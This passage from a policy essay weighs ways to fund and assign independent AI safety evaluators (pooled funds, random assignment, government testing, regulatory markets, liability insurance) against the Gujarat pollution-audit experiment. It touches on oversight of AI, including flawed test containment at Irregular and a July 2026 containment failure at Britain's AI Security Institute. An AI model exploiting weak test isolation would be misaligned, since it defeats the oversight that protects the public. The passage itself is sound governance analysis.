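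The evidence on liability comes mainly from insurance. American Nuclear Insurers covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. The plants pay the insurer, but a lenient inspection could cost it a great deal of money. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American plants. The government also inspected the plants, so the insurers' contribution is hard to estimate.

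### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund for AI assessments. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million a year at 2025 levels, and donors could add more. The fund would choose and pay qualified assessors, and replace each developer's assessors after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

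If Irregular tested a model under this scheme, the developer would pay the fund, and the fund would decide whether to hire Irregular again, so the developer couldn't reward a lenient result with another contract. The sums look adequate even for the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The conflict would partly move to the fund, whose managers would want developers to keep paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum could convene the founders and provide the initial funding. They propose voluntary contributions, so a developer that received a damaging report could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need a law.

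A fund alone also wouldn't guarantee publication or access. The proposal calls for sufficient access and a protected way to report interference, but doesn't specify who would decide what the public can read. A fund would remove one of a developer's means of influence, but the developer might still be able to veto a report. Tlaie also has a possible financial interest in the idea, since he develops tools for assessing cyber risks from AI at the nonprofit SaferAI, and a fund might pay for such work.

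### Random or public assignment

A government could copy the Gujarat scheme more closely. A developer with a new model would pay a fixed fee into a public pool. Officials would draw an evaluator from an approved list, excluding any with ties to the developer. The evaluator would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, and a second evaluator would repeat a sample of the tests.

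This would stop a developer from assembling a lenient panel by rehiring only the firms it liked. But evaluators would have to please whoever controlled the list. An official could remove a firm that embarrassed the government, or keep an incompetent one with political connections. A public draw and an appeals process would reduce this risk.

The greatest difficulty is the shortage of AI evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the Gujarat plants, and more wanted to work under the new rules than the researchers could use. If only three firms could run an advanced hacking test, and one were excluded because it sells defences to the developer, the draw would decide only which of the other two was the tester and which was the checker.

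Changing evaluators frequently also has drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and that cooling-off periods for staff could make recruitment harder. Duflo and colleagues accept the general point and suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit work where the assessor first has to learn a lot about the client.

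Officials would also have to set the fee. Officials in Gujarat could start from the regulator's standard charges for taking samples, but no such tariff exists for attacking an AI model. Model access alone can be very valuable, as it was in METR's investigation at OpenAI. If the fee were too low, evaluators might cut corners, as the Gujarat auditors had done.

### Government-run testing

Governments can also fund tests from taxes and have their own staff run them, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from hiring contractors, giving grants to outside groups and leaving the work to developers. It proposes considering first which of these could do a particular job and then which would be suitable, because the most skilled organisation may have a conflict of interest.

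When government staff test a model, its developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. If the government instead paid a contractor such as Irregular, taxpayers would cover the fee, but the firm might still have a reason to please the developer, because it might hope for work from it later. To limit this conflict of interest, the government would have to ban such work for a period or at least require the firm to disclose it.

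Political interests could replace commercial ones. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may be in a dispute with one of them. For example, the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). There is no evidence in this case that politics changed a test result, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

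Critics of government testing usually argue that governments lack expertise. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that nearly all the relevant knowledge is in the AI industry, which makes risks hard for both officials and insurers to assess. The British institute has shown that a government can recruit capable testers, but it started with staff and partners who had close ties to developers. Its containment failure in July 2026 shows that public money doesn't guarantee a safe test environment.

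### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market in regulation. The government would license private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulator would impose requirements and could collect fines, while the government would supervise the regulators. The IVOs in the congressional bills are a version of this idea.

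The company directly pays the regulator it has chosen, as in Gujarat before the reforms, but a different party sets the goal. The earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments set the outcomes regulators have to achieve, and that companies can switch between licensed regulators. The regulators aren't supposed to compete on how far they meet public goals, so they would compete on things such as cost.

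Suppose a government required that a model not let an unskilled person break into a hospital network. One private regulator might run lengthy tests before each release, while another might monitor users closely afterwards. A developer could hire whichever met the requirement for less money, which would give regulators a reason to find better methods. The developer would have less power to write its own rules, and the law would not need to specify technical details that soon go out of date.

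The scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator fails. Gujarat's regulator could find false reports by sampling wastewater, but a government trying to prevent a rare AI catastrophe might not be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one until the catastrophe happened. If failures go unnoticed, the easiest way for a regulator to cut costs is to be lenient, and companies can switch to one that is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises current IVO proposals because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

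Connecticut may provide some practical evidence. A law enacted in spring 2026 set up a multi-year pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it from lawsuits. Five IVOs would be enough for companies to shop around, so the state would do well to track whether companies move towards those that certify most easily.

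### Mandatory liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would pay a premium to an insurer, which would compensate victims if the developer were liable for certain harms. Before setting the premium, the insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. The evaluator would then work for a company that loses money if a dangerous model passes too easily.

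Trout argues against a broad insurance requirement with cover of around $100 million, because he expects that insurers would compete for customers and do little to study the worst risks. He prefers a narrow requirement that only the leading developers carry cover, perhaps $2 billion or more, for specified catastrophes. His proposal would also bar "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself, and no outsider would have a reason to check its work.

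Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this much cover voluntarily. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to about $300 million, according to CSIS, and Trout's $2 billion minimum is almost seven times that. He expects annual premiums of 6–10% of the limit even for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, the $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

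Insurance would create new conflicts of interest. A mutual insurer would return some control to the industry. Trout replies that no single developer would control the board. However, all of them would still benefit from low premiums and undemanding inspections. An insurer can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Lawyers supplied by some cyber insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

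An insurer that covered the whole industry might also prefer weak industry standards, because courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with common practice. Trout would address this by making developers liable for specified catastrophes even if they weren't negligent. Without such a rule, an evaluator's method that becomes customary could influence what courts count as reasonable care, even though no legislature has approved it.

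**Cyber insurance.** Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In 2012 American officials hoped that cyber insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies that used them. But most insurers relied on questionnaires and set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly, and one that improved its security often paid the same premium.

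Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require measures such as a second step when logging in. He also argues that even crude premiums discourage recklessness if they rise with the scale of a company's activity. This is a reasonable argument for slowing a race between developers, but a premium based only on size wouldn't reward a developer for hiring a stricter evaluator. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund his research.)

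In practice, insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to an April 2026 news story cited by CSIS. CSIS attributes much of this to insurers being unable to see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. It recommends licensing IVOs to supply that information, so insurance would still depend on competent evaluators.

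Insurance for catastrophes would also have covered few, if any, of the losses from Irregular's faulty tests, because the damage was far too small. An insurer might still have asked how the developer isolated its tests, for the same reasons an IVO might have.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The market for AI security tests is much smaller than the ones economists have studied. Losing one developer as a client could therefore hurt an evaluator far more than losing one plant would hurt a Gujarat auditor. The small number of developers also makes bias harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see that auditors were reporting improbably many results just under the limit. Each developer publishes only a few system cards a year, which is too few to show such a pattern.

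There are also few competent evaluators, and developers control what those evaluators can see. The back-checkers in Gujarat could visit plants unannounced, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that AI auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection, and that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Changing who pays would not solve these problems, though steadier funding might bring in more evaluators.

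The hardest problem is that AI evaluations often have no agreed correct answer. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants using the same procedures, and the law set limits for them. Two AI evaluators might give a model different tools or budgets and reach different results without either making a mistake. Paying evaluators for accuracy would require a fixed setup and could discourage them from trying unusual attacks that a checker was unlikely to reproduce.

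*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Gujarat's auditors had less need for this option because they could measure pollution directly.

Other parts of a security test are easier to check. A second firm could rerun a sample of capture-the-flag challenges with the same tools and budget and see whether the model still found the flags. It could also make surprise visits to check whether the test machines could reach the internet, a question with a definite answer. Such a back-check could have exposed Irregular's error months before Anthropic found it.
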